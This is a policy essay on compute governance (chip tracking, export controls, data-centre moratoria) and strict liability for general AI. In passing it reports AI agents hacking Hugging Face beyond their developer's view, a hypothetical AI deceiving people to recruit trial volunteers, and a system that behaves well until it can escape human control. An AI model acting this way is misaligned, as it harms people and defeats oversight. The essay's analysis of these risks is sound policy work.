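A government can enforce a compute cap only if it knows who has enough computing power to exceed it. Computing power is easier to track than algorithms or skilled people, because a frontier training run needs tens of thousands of specialised chips, in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. Many safety advocates therefore want chip governance, meaning rules and built-in hardware features that control who may use AI chips, where, and for how much computation. Some ethics critics also want to limit data centres, mainly because of the energy, water, land and public money they use.

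### Who makes the chips

Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use to train large models, while Google and Amazon design their own. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all the advanced ones. To print the finest patterns on silicon, TSMC needs machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. It buys other essential equipment from a few suppliers, including Japan's Tokyo Electron.

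A state with access to these companies' records can work out roughly how many AI chips exist and who first bought them. It can also step in at several points, with very different delays before each step takes effect. If it blocks sales of ASML's machines, the supply of chips falls a few years later, because factories take that long to build. If it blocks a shipment of finished chips, the buyer is affected within months. A switch inside the chip could stop a training run the same day.

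The count has gaps because owners resell chips and rent them out. Chinese companies also design and make their own AI chips, which don't appear in the records of American or Dutch companies. Each restriction on foreign chips gives Chinese buyers another reason to choose domestic ones.

### What a chip could check or refuse

Most proposals for on-chip controls build on a secret key that manufacturers already put in the hardware of current AI chips. The chip signs messages with this key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm which chip signed them. Aguirre compares the features he wants with the security features in modern phones. An AI chip could block work that a regulator has not approved, much as a phone can block software that its maker has not signed.

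A location check uses the delay in a chip's reply to limit how far away the chip can be. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs and returns it, and the server measures the delay. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the signed reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 3,000 km there and back, so the chip is at most 1,500 km away. It is usually much nearer, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and the chip needs time to sign.

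A reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is within about 1,500 km of the server. That rules out mainland China if the server is in Singapore, but not if it is in Bangkok, which is only about 1,300 km from the Chinese city of Kunming. A server in Bangkok would need a limit of about 5 milliseconds to rule out all of China. A slow reply doesn't show whether the chip is in China, because congestion can delay replies from anywhere. The check also locates the key rather than the chip itself, so it is only as reliable as the protection that keeps the key inside the chip.

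Nvidia already sells chips that its customers can track in roughly this way. Its Fleet Intelligence software uses communication delays and server data to judge whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy of such checks at about 20 miles at best, Voltgrid News reports in *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). At the speed of light, that requires timing a signal's round trip to within about 0.2 milliseconds. An accuracy of 20 miles is enough to identify a country in most cases, but not a building.

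On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require its Fleet Intelligence software at "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips) outside the United States, but it gave no start date. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the tool monitors more than 100,000 chips, about as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-6 Astra. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites to check that its products are still there. As Nvidia describes it, the software reports on chips and does not shut them down.

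A list of permitted connections would go further by limiting how many chips can work together. Each chip would hold a list of other chips and exchange data only with those. Chips that train a large model together have to share results constantly, so the length of the list limits the size of the training run. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at full speed, so a closed group of 1,000 would need 32 years to reach Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, but only twelve days to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP in MIRI's draft treaty. Lists could also show an inspector that two groups of AI copies are separate, which Aguirre's speed limit requires. The lists would be less useful if developers learned to train well over slow or occasional connections.

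Metering would let a regulator ration computation. The chip would count its operations, or just its hours, and stop when its licence ran out unless it received a signed renewal. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs about 116 days at full speed to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. With thirty-day licences, the regulator would have to approve three renewals before the run got that far, and could end the run by withholding one, without having to find or seize the cluster. But a fault at the licensing office could shut down every service running on the affected chips.

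In attested training, the chips would sign a record of the code, the data and the number of operations used to make a model. To keep the data private, they could record only a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. An inspector could later compare the fingerprints with the files and confirm that the declared run produced the model's weights. The signed record would also replace outside estimates of training compute with exact figures. But it would not rule out other training on chips the inspector did not know about, so attestation is only useful alongside a good count of the chips.

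Of these functions, only the location check is in commercial use, and only as software. Fleet Intelligence also uses cryptography to verify that a chip is intact, an early component of attested training. The rest of attested training exists only as research prototypes. Connection lists and metered licences that regulators control are still proposals.

### American export law

American law mainly controls where chips go and who uses them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security is in charge of these controls. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau announced a rule to stop companies from getting round shipment limits by renting chips in third countries.

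That rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes two main changes. Sellers now need a licence to supply advanced chips for data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. They also need one to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer qualifies as American. The first change matters more for a compute cap, because it covers who uses the chips as well as the chips themselves.

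Congress is close to passing three more measures in the annual defence bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes the measures as of 4 December. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell line to China for at least 18 months, restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment and give allied countries 150 days to align their rules. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.

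None of the three was law on that date. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had just given the last approval they needed to join the package. It was the first time he had signalled support, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

The Chip Security Act comes closest to the on-chip controls that safety advocates want, but it is weaker than its name suggests. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal experience, reviews the version that a House committee passed in March in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. The bill would let the Commerce Department choose just one of several mechanisms, including timed location signals and "periodic" inspections. Rehman objects that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections are, because otherwise the owner can move things before the auditors arrive.

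The deadlines are also long. Commerce would have a year to require a basic mechanism, up from 180 days in the May 2025 version. It would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, if it chose to. If Congress passed the act this month, the stronger mechanisms might not be compulsory until December 2030. If training methods become three times more efficient each year, the compute needed for a given ability would fall 81-fold over those four years.

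In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia staff privately told him that tracking is feasible, as Newsroom America reports in *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. However, Nvidia is about to require location software from its own customers, so it can hardly call all tracking infeasible.

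More importantly, the act applies only to chips that leave the United States. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI could fill an American data centre with untracked chips and train any model they liked. Scott opened a December hearing by describing a race with China and said that "losing this race is not an option". Controls meant to win that race give American developers priority access to the hardware and no reason to stop building general AI.

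### Smuggling and rented chips

At that hearing, on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as the first time Huang had acknowledged the smuggling to China. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang maintained Nvidia had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards.

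Renting chips abroad may matter as much as smuggling them. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Scott cites reports that Chinese developers remotely use advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. If those reports are right, this is a fairly direct example of displacement, because the United States restricted shipments to one country and some of the training moved to its neighbours. The November rule is meant to close that route, though regulators and companies will have to settle what counts as "significant" computing.

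A higher compute cap could be enforced even if more chips escaped control. A smuggler would need roughly 100,000 H100s to break Aguirre's cap within months, but only 1,000 to break MIRI's within weeks. A control system that loses one chip in a hundred might be good enough for Aguirre's cap but useless for MIRI's.

### Whether rival states could check each other

In July 2026 Beijing denounced the American plan to add the three bills to the defence package, saying it threatened global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

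China also proposed export controls on 16 October, covering 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers running a restricted model overseas but exempts access through websites and apps, as well as technology that is already public. Like the American rules, these controls would restrict exports but would not stop a developer from training a larger model at home.

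The two governments did talk about AI that autumn. In September the United States announced a regular AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account called for AI to stay "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement included this. On these accounts, the talks produced a way to discuss AI and some general principles,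 but no limit that an inspector could check.

If the two countries agreed on a limit, each would first have to find the other's large clusters. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 100,000 of them use about 140 megawatts. A site that size needs heavy power lines and a lot of cooling equipment, which satellites can see. A cluster of 1,000 uses only 1.4 megawatts, less than many factories and office complexes.

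The smaller cluster is also harder to police because its training run is shorter. Monthly inspectors would have three or four chances to catch 100,000 chips before they reached 10²⁷ FLOP, but a run of 10²⁴ FLOP on 1,000 chips could easily start and finish between visits. Mutual checks therefore look feasible for a cap near Aguirre's level but doubtful for one near MIRI's, and only the lower MIRI cap has much chance of holding back general AI.

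The records for such a check are also incomplete. The Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department keep a list of the location and user of every exported advanced chip, and Rehman argues that the list should be compulsory because it could later help to verify a treaty. The list would omit Chinese-made chips, chips that stay in the United States, and chips already smuggled. China would have to declare the smuggled chips, and it might refuse unless the United States promised not to punish the companies that held them.

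Inspectors would then have to find out what the clusters were doing. China is unlikely to trust a control feature in an American chip, because it might hide a way to shut the chip down, and the United States would have the same worry about a Chinese one. The two countries could instead build monitoring devices together and attach them to the network cables between the chips, with both sides allowed to take sample devices apart. They could also station inspectors from both countries at each site, as MIRI's draft proposes. Either arrangement would let foreign officials closely observe valuable commercial and military work, and neither government has shown much willingness to accept that.

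### Stopping construction

Limits on data centres avoid the problem of tracking chips one by one, because a large building with its own substation is hard to hide. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced S. 4214, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), in the U.S. Senate, which referred it to the Commerce Committee. The bill would ban anyone from starting, continuing or upgrading an AI data centre from the day it became law until Congress had passed certain other laws and expressly ended the moratorium.

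Those laws would have to require the federal government to approve AI products before release and ensure that workers share in the economic gains. They would also set terms for later data centres, including a local right to refuse them, no subsidies and no increase in consumers' electricity bills. The bill's findings quote the 2023 pause letter and the call to prohibit superintelligence, along with company leaders' predictions that AI will eliminate millions of jobs.

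A site would count as an AI data centre if its operator used it to develop or run AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. It would also count if it could draw more than 20 megawatts and either delivered at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or used liquid to cool the hardware. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 20 megawatts can power about 14,000 H100s. At full speed, they would perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 20 hours and 10²⁷ in a little over two years.

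The moratorium would cap compute indirectly, by stopping the growth of American data-centre capacity. Existing data centres could keep running, and the largest could still complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP. Developers could keep enlarging their training runs for a while by shifting chips from other work. A company that now uses a tenth of its chips for its largest run could make that run ten times larger by using all of them, which is less than a year and a half of growth at the recent rate. After that, it would have to rely on longer runs and better methods.

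The ban on upgrades could turn out to be the most important part, but the bill doesn't define "upgrade". If owners could replace old chips with faster ones and call it maintenance, computing capacity would keep rising at existing sites. The Secretary of Energy could inspect sites and demand documents, and would publish quarterly reports on each centre's energy use, water use, noise, wages and much else. Those reports would not have to include the number of chips or the size of any training run. Outsiders could use the energy figures to estimate the most computation a site could have done, but they couldn't tell what it was for.

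The moratorium on new data centres also applies regardless of how general the AI is. It would stop new centres for weather forecasting or protein design as well as those for AGI, but a developer could still use all of an existing centre for AGI.

The AI Now Institute's April 2026 data centre toolkit gives communities and legislators more ways to resist construction. Its *AI Regulation* page recommends keeping permits under state and local control and preventing the president from using emergency powers to override zoning laws. It also recommends that Congress end federal subsidies, attach public conditions to any future investment and rule out a bailout for AI companies that fail. Many of the page's other proposals concern uses of AI, such as bans on predictive policing and emotion detection. The page does not propose a limit on training compute.

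Some of these measures would slow construction only slightly. One of the subsidies lets a company deduct the whole cost of equipment from its taxable profit in the first year. Spreading the deduction evenly over five years, at a 21% tax rate and 8% interest, would cost the company about 3% of the purchase price, which developers who expect to build AGI would pay. A refused permit is a much bigger obstacle to a project, but the developer can apply in another county or state. Local refusals would limit construction nationally only if nearly every locality refused.

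Congress has not yet moved far in this direction. Senate Democrats blocked a separate House bill meant to protect households from data centres' energy costs, arguing that it didn't go far enough, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*.

### Whether the work would move abroad

A moratorium in the United States alone would give developers a strong reason to build elsewhere. Under the November export rule, a qualifying American company can still send its chips to Malaysia or Brazil without the new country licence if the exporter reports the transaction. The companies already rent computers in many countries.

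The Sanders bill is meant to close this route. It would ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for training or running AI models at scale, to any country without laws comparable to those the bill requires at home. Probably no country has a full set of such laws, so the effect would be close to a worldwide embargo on American AI hardware. Foreign governments could regain access by adopting similar laws, which gives them a reason to do so.

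The embargo would not remove chips from data centres that already exist abroad, and nothing in the bill stops an American developer from renting those data centres. China could go on making its own chips and might find many new customers. The United States would need help from Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan to prevent that, and the recent bargaining over the MATCH Act suggests that this help would be hard to get. Lawmakers dropped an outright ban on servicing restricted machines in China and would instead require companies such as ASML to get American permission. Faisal reports that ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China.

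The bill would probably delay the next generation of American models by a year or more and make their developers depend on hardware they already have. The delay would be shorter if developers could rent enough capacity abroad, and longer if the embargo held and the allied chipmaking countries joined it.

### Surveillance and concentrated power

Critics of chip governance object that a government able to see where every large computer is and what it runs could use those records to find out which university, newspaper or opposition party was running a model it disliked. Supporters reply that the monitoring features can be designed to reveal very little. A location accurate to 20 miles identifies only a city, a meter needs to report only one total, and a hash confirms that a file is unchanged without showing its contents. Legislators can also exempt small clusters.

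The exemption is the weak part of that reply, because regulators would have to lower the cap as methods improved and monitor ever smaller clusters to keep the cap working.

A licence that expires also gives power to whoever signs the renewals. A government that held the signing key could shut down a rival's hospitals and banks along with its training runs. A thief who stole the key could do the same, or could keep a forbidden run going. One answer is to divide the key. If a renewal needed signatures from any three of five authorities, two of them acting together could neither stop the chips by refusing to sign nor keep a forbidden run going. If it needed signatures from both the United States and China, either could shut down the other's chips at will. The two countries might accept that for a few declared training centres, but would be unlikely to accept it for all the computers their economies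 depend on.

Dividing the key helps less when one government controls the chip companies and can order them to act. In June 2026 the American government used its existing export control powers to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. Supporters of chip governance can fairly answer that the government has such powers anyway, and that a law with fixed thresholds and a right of appeal would leave officials less discretion than they have now.

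Ethics critics also doubt controls on hardware because they may protect the largest companies. Nvidia's new tracking requirement applies to neoclouds outside the United States. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, cloud providers in that region reportedly had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. Nvidia, which sells most of the world's AI chips, is thus also collecting data on how its customers use them. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a hardware supplier with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that honest customers there now face "an entirely new layer of compliance", though he supports safeguards that keep out bad buyers.

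A freeze on construction would favour incumbents even more, because companies could keep their existing large data centres while newcomers could not build any. However, a compute cap limits the biggest developers first, and without any limit their lead in hardware would probably keep growing. Sanders pairs the freeze with laws to spread the gains, but the freeze would begin immediately, before Congress had acted to share them.

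## Strict liability for autonomous general systems

A liability rule makes a developer pay if its model does harm but, unlike compute caps and chip controls, doesn't stop the developer from building it. The rule therefore prevents AGI only when the expected liability exceeds the expected profit. Aguirre proposes such a rule for general AI that falls below his compute cap, partly because legislators could pass it quickly, without first writing detailed safety standards.

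### Negligence, strict liability and shared liability

Courts decide most American injury cases under negligence, also called fault-based liability. The injured person must prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Courts usually define care narrowly, as the law professor Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?* After a car crash, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people or whether the driver needed such a large car. By the same logic, a developer that ran all the standard safety tests would probably win in court if a criminal bypassed its safeguards and used the model for a huge scam, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were weak. The court would consider the tests, but not whether anyone should have built the model.

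Under strict liability, defendants must pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. Courts apply it to "abnormally dangerous" activities, meaning uncommon ones that can put other people at great risk even when everyone is careful. For example, a blasting company is liable if its rubble hits a passer-by, and the owner of a pet tiger is liable if it bites a neighbour. The victim must still prove that the activity caused the harm, and the harm must come from whatever makes the activity dangerous.

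Weil thinks courts could already treat frontier AI development this way. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, made a similar case after agents running on OpenAI's experimental models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, questions whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot remove the risk that AI agents pose to outsiders. One obstacle is that the activity has to be uncommon. Few companies train frontier models but many people use them, so whether it counts as uncommon may depend on whether a judge looks at training or use.

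Joint and several liability lets a victim collect full damages from any one of the parties responsible for a harm. Suppose a court awards $100 million and finds a developer 60% responsible, the cloud company that hosted the model 30%, and a small firm that turned the model into an agent 10%. If the victim collects the whole sum from the cloud company, that company has to recover the other $70 million from the developer and the small firm. If the small firm is bankrupt, the other two bear its $10 million. Aguirre wants this rule because many companies may contribute to one AI system. The rule would also give a rich cloud company a reason to find out what its customers are building.

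### Aguirre's rule and its safe harbours

*Keep the Future Human* proposes in its appendixes that legislators declare it abnormally dangerous to create or operate an advanced AI system that is highly general, capable and autonomous. Anyone who trained or operated one would be strictly, jointly and severally liable for any harm it caused. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. The law would also set out when a judge could order a developer to stop.

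A developer could avoid the stricter rule through any one of five safe harbours, each of which would return it to ordinary negligence.

| Safe harbour | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Compute at least ten times below Aguirre's caps, so at most 10²⁶ FLOP for training and 10¹⁹ FLOP per second for running | A small language model |
| Weak | Roughly below human experts at its intended tasks | A trustworthy but limited personal assistant |
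| Narrow | A fixed, quite limited set of tasks that the developer designed and trained it for | A self-driving car |
| Passive | Very little ability to act or do complex tasks without direct human control, even after modest modification | A system that only answers questions |
| Safe | A proof of safety, or a risk analysis showing negligible expected harm | None yet at the level of AGI |

To show that a system is small, a developer would only have to supply credible estimates of its compute. The other four conditions would require a safety case, which is a documented argument that the system meets the condition, and an agency or an agency-accredited auditor would have to approve it. In a negligence case the victim has to show that the developer did something wrong, but here the developer would have to show in advance that its system qualifies for the milder rule.

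### How the safe harbours would steer developers

A company with a powerful general model could turn it into an agent that runs a business unsupervised, and accept strict liability for everything the agent does. Or it could use the same staff and chips to build a narrow system for designing drugs, and face only ordinary negligence claims. If the two plans promised similar profits, the company would build the drug-design system. Unlike a compute cap, this rule directly increases developers' liability for combining generality with autonomy and high ability.

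The passive safe harbour may cover very few systems. Aguirre concedes that greatly improving one of the three properties tends to improve the others, and that it may be hard to build a very general and capable model that nobody can easily make autonomous. His condition must hold even after modest modification, such as adding a software wrapper, so the leading chatbots would probably fail it. Strict liability would then apply to products already on sale as well as to future AGI, which would make it a stronger deterrent but harder to enact.

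The small safe harbour has the opposite problem, because it covers more capable models as training methods improve. If training efficiency triples each year, a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today would qualify in about two years. Its developer could then avoid strict liability by filing a compute estimate, however autonomous the model was, unless legislators lowered the safe harbour's threshold along with the cap.

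Aguirre cites the transport of hazardous materials as a precedent. Legislation and court decisions have made carriers strictly liable for harm from explosives, gasoline, poisons, infectious agents and radioactive waste. Companies still carry gasoline, but they take care, buy insurance and pass the cost on to their customers. Strict liability makes people pay for the harm an activity does, so the activity ends only if paying makes it unprofitable.

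### When the harm is larger than the company

With AGI, the developer might not be able to pay for the harm. Suppose, for illustration, that a company worth $500 billion can gain $50 billion by building an AGI, with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, twice the gain, so on average the project does more harm than good.

A court could order the company to pay the full $10 trillion, but the company can lose only the $500 billion it has. Its expected liability is therefore 1% of $500 billion, or $5 billion, which leaves it with an expected gain of $45 billion. Strict liability would stop the project only if the chance of disaster were above 10%, even though the project is not worthwhile for society at any chance above 0.5%.

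Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). His example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that decides to build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, because it can lose only the $100 million. This limit makes the utility too willing to build the plant and leads it to spend too little on safety once the plant is built.

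In Shavell's model, care costs *x* and reduces the probability of an accident, *p*(*x*). If an accident does harm *h*, the best level of care for society is the one that minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*

An injurer with assets *y* instead minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) × (the smaller of *y* and *h*)

When *y* is less than *h*, the injurer takes too little care, and the poorest injurers take none. In the AGI example, suppose a precaution costs $4 billion and halves the chance of disaster. It would reduce the expected harm by $50 billion but the company's expected liability by only $2.5 billion, so the company would not buy it.

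Shavell also found that negligence can produce more care than strict liability when injurers cannot pay in full. If courts required that $4 billion precaution, the company would buy it, because doing so would remove its entire $5 billion of expected liability. This finding counts against Aguirre's proposal to move the most dangerous systems from negligence to strict liability, but there are two good replies. First, courts can require a precaution only if someone knows what it is, and researchers don't yet know which precautions would make an AGI safe. Second, under negligence, a company that had taken the required care would owe nothing for the danger that remained, so it would have even less reason to abandon the project.

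### Compulsory insurance

Legislators could require developers to insure against the harm they might do. If the company in the example had to insure the full $10 trillion, a fair premium would be $100 billion and the project would lose money. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) gives a smaller example of the same effect. Someone with $100,000 and a 1% chance of doing $1 million of harm has an expected liability of only $1,000. If the law requires them to buy $500,000 of cover, the premium alone is $5,000.

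Insurance can also make people more careful if the insurer can observe their precautions. Cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point then saves this person $500 in premiums, whereas without insurance it would reduce their expected liability by $100. If the insurer can't observe precautions, the premium stays the same whatever the person does, and insurance makes them less careful. In Shavell's earlier paper, people with full compulsory cover take no care at all in this case.

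AI developers are hard to observe. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted it days later. If OpenAI could not see what its own agents were doing, an outside insurer would struggle to judge how safe they were. Weil accepts that regulators and insurers would need better ways to evaluate models before setting requirements and premiums.

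No insurer could credibly promise to pay $10 trillion, about a third of what the American economy produces in a year, so a requirement to insure the full amount would work as a ban. A more realistic $500 billion policy would double the money at stake and raise the company's expected cost to $10 billion, still well below the $50 billion gain. The company's own assets and its insurance would have to total $5 trillion to cancel the gain.

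According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, Weil now proposes insurance requirements that increase with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. Legislators could set the required amount high enough to make AGI uninsurable while keeping ordinary models insurable. The decision to stop AGI would then be theirs.

A simpler alternative is to require developers to own a minimum amount of assets. Shavell objects that this excludes firms that could pay for the expected harm but not for the worst case. In AI, it would also limit the field to the largest companies, which is one of the outcomes the ethics critics most want to avoid.

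### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's main proposal, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, is to make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. Courts would do this through punitive damages, which they award on top of compensation, usually to punish bad conduct. When an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been much worse, the developer would pay for that harm and also for the risk of the disaster that did not happen.

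One of his examples is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a drug with dangerous side effects. It cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some of them become seriously ill. Neither the developer nor the drug company wanted this. The victims' injuries are small enough to compensate, but they show that the system will deceive people to reach its goal, and a more capable system could cause far more harm the same way.

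The proposal depends on how often near misses happen. If there are 1,000 for each catastrophe, a court could spread the $10 trillion over them and award $10 billion for each. With a 1% chance of catastrophe, the company would expect about ten near misses and expect to pay $100 billion, the full expected harm. If there were only ten near misses per catastrophe, the award would be $1 trillion for each, but the company could pay only half of that. It would expect a tenth of a near miss, and so expect to pay about $50 billion, roughly what it hopes to gain. With only one near miss per catastrophe, the expected payment would fall to $5 billion, the same as under ordinary strict liability.

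Weil uses the same two ratios and doubts that ten warnings per catastrophe would be enough to deter developers. In that case, he would consider a backstop such as requiring approval before release, which medicines already need.

Near misses seem to be common so far. Porcaro describes the data taken in the July attack as fairly benign, since the agents were looking for answers to a hacking test. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) mentions reports that AI companies were investigating thousands of attacks and similar events. But the most dangerous system may give the fewest warnings. Weil points out that a system that understood its situation might behave well until it could escape human control. Developers would also have a strong incentive to train away small, embarrassing failures, which might hide the larger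 danger without removing it.

Courts would have trouble making such awards in any case. They would have to estimate the probability and cost of a disaster that has never happened, and Weil says researchers still need to develop methods for this. The US Supreme Court also said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten times the compensation or more would satisfy the Constitution's due process requirement. A $10 billion award for a near miss that did $10 million of damage would be a thousand times the compensation.

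### Executives, partners and court orders

Aguirre expects that lawsuits against AI companies would take years and end in fines too small to matter to them, so he wants executives to be personally liable. An executive has far less money than the company, so collecting it would do little to solve the judgment-proof problem, but the threat of losing everything or going to prison might do more. Shavell likewise suggests criminal penalties for people who would not be deterred by losing their assets, though he notes that these penalties are costly to impose.

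Aguirre's condition for executive liability is weak because it requires gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Executives who followed normal industry practice would probably not be liable, even if that practice was to build AGI.

Shavell would also extend liability to others who have some control over the injurer, such as a parent company. Joint and several liability similarly covers the companies that host and operate the model. In the example, partners with another $4.5 trillion between them would bring the total at stake to $5 trillion and cancel the expected gain. They would then have good reason to veto the project, unless they could avoid the law by moving the work into a separate company with few assets.

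An injunction, a court order to stop, doesn't depend on anyone's assets. Aguirre includes it in case the threat of liability is not enough, and it is the only part of his liability rule that could stop a training run directly. But someone has to learn of the run, bring a case and persuade a judge of the danger before the model is finished. Companies usually keep such plans secret, so injunctions would work much better if developers also had to report large runs in advance. The judge would also have to decide, with few settled standards, whether a model that does not yet exist is too dangerous to build.

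### Harms that lawsuits cannot reach

Under Aguirre's strict liability rule, a victim does not have to show which developer was careless but must still prove that the model caused the harm. If an agent hacks a hospital, investigators may be able to trace the attack to one model. Tracing harm is much harder when a model's advice passes through several people and other programs before anyone gets hurt.

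Some harms, such as Weil's examples of election interference and misinformation, give no individual a legal claim. A worker who loses a job because an employer bought a better machine generally can't sue the maker, and neither can a citizen who thinks AI companies have become too powerful. An AGI could therefore do several of the things its critics fear most without making its developer liable. Weil also describes a company that publishes a powerful model's weights and so pushes its rivals to rush out unsafe products. Someone injured by a rival's product cannot plausibly sue the company that published the weights.

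Nobody could sue after human extinction, and a lesser catastrophe could still destroy the courts. A disaster that killed a million people might leave the courts intact, but the damages would bankrupt the developer. If a court valued each life at $10 million, the damages would come to the $10 trillion in the example. Once the company was bankrupt, additional deaths would not increase the amount it paid.

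Developers might also move abroad. A foreign company would still be liable for harm it did in a country with strict rules, but if it had no assets there, the victims might never collect. Weil suggests treaties under which countries would enforce each other's judgments. Governments are even harder to deter, because the law often protects them from being sued and officials respond more to political pressure than to damages. Strict liability would therefore do little to stop a government from building AGI for its armed forces.

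### Product liability and the new bills

The broadest strict rule is the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person will have to prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. When technical complexity makes this proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely.

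Only individuals can claim under the directive, and they can claim for harms such as injury, damaged property and lost data but not for purely financial loss. The directive applies to a photo app in the same way as to a general model, so it gives developers no particular reason to avoid generality. It would probably not apply to an AGI that a company was still testing in its own laboratory.

The EU dropped a second measure, the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission had proposed in 2022. The directive would have helped people sue over careless uses of AI by letting courts presume that the carelessness caused the harm and order companies to disclose evidence. This would have made negligence easier to prove, but it would not have introduced strict liability. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

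The closest American equivalent to the product directive is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee says the act would classify AI systems as products and let victims sue in federal court. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* lists defective design, inadequate warnings and strict liability for unreasonably dangerous products among the grounds for suing, and shows the bill still in committee. According to the National Law Review, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could also sue, and the act would apply to harm that happened before it passed. Developers could meet most of the act's requirements by making a safer product with better warnings.

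Two state bills are closer to Aguirre's idea. The New York State Assembly's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. Their developers would be strictly liable when a model injured someone other than its user by doing something that would be negligent, wrongful or criminal if a person did it. The victim would have to show that neither the user nor anyone who modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have expected it. A developer couldn't avoid liability by arguing that software has no intentions, because the court would presume the state of mind that a person acting the same way would have had.

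The New York bill exempts a developer from strict liability if the model met the standard of care for a person doing the same job. The developer also has a defence if the model only failed to do a task as well as its user expected, in a way that would not be a wrong if a person did it. In effect, the developer would pay if a court found that the model itself was negligent. A developer whose AGI behaved like a careful professional would owe nothing under this rule, so the bill rewards making AGI behave well rather than deciding not to build it. The bill had not moved beyond committee by January 2026, according to BillTrack50's *NY A08833*.

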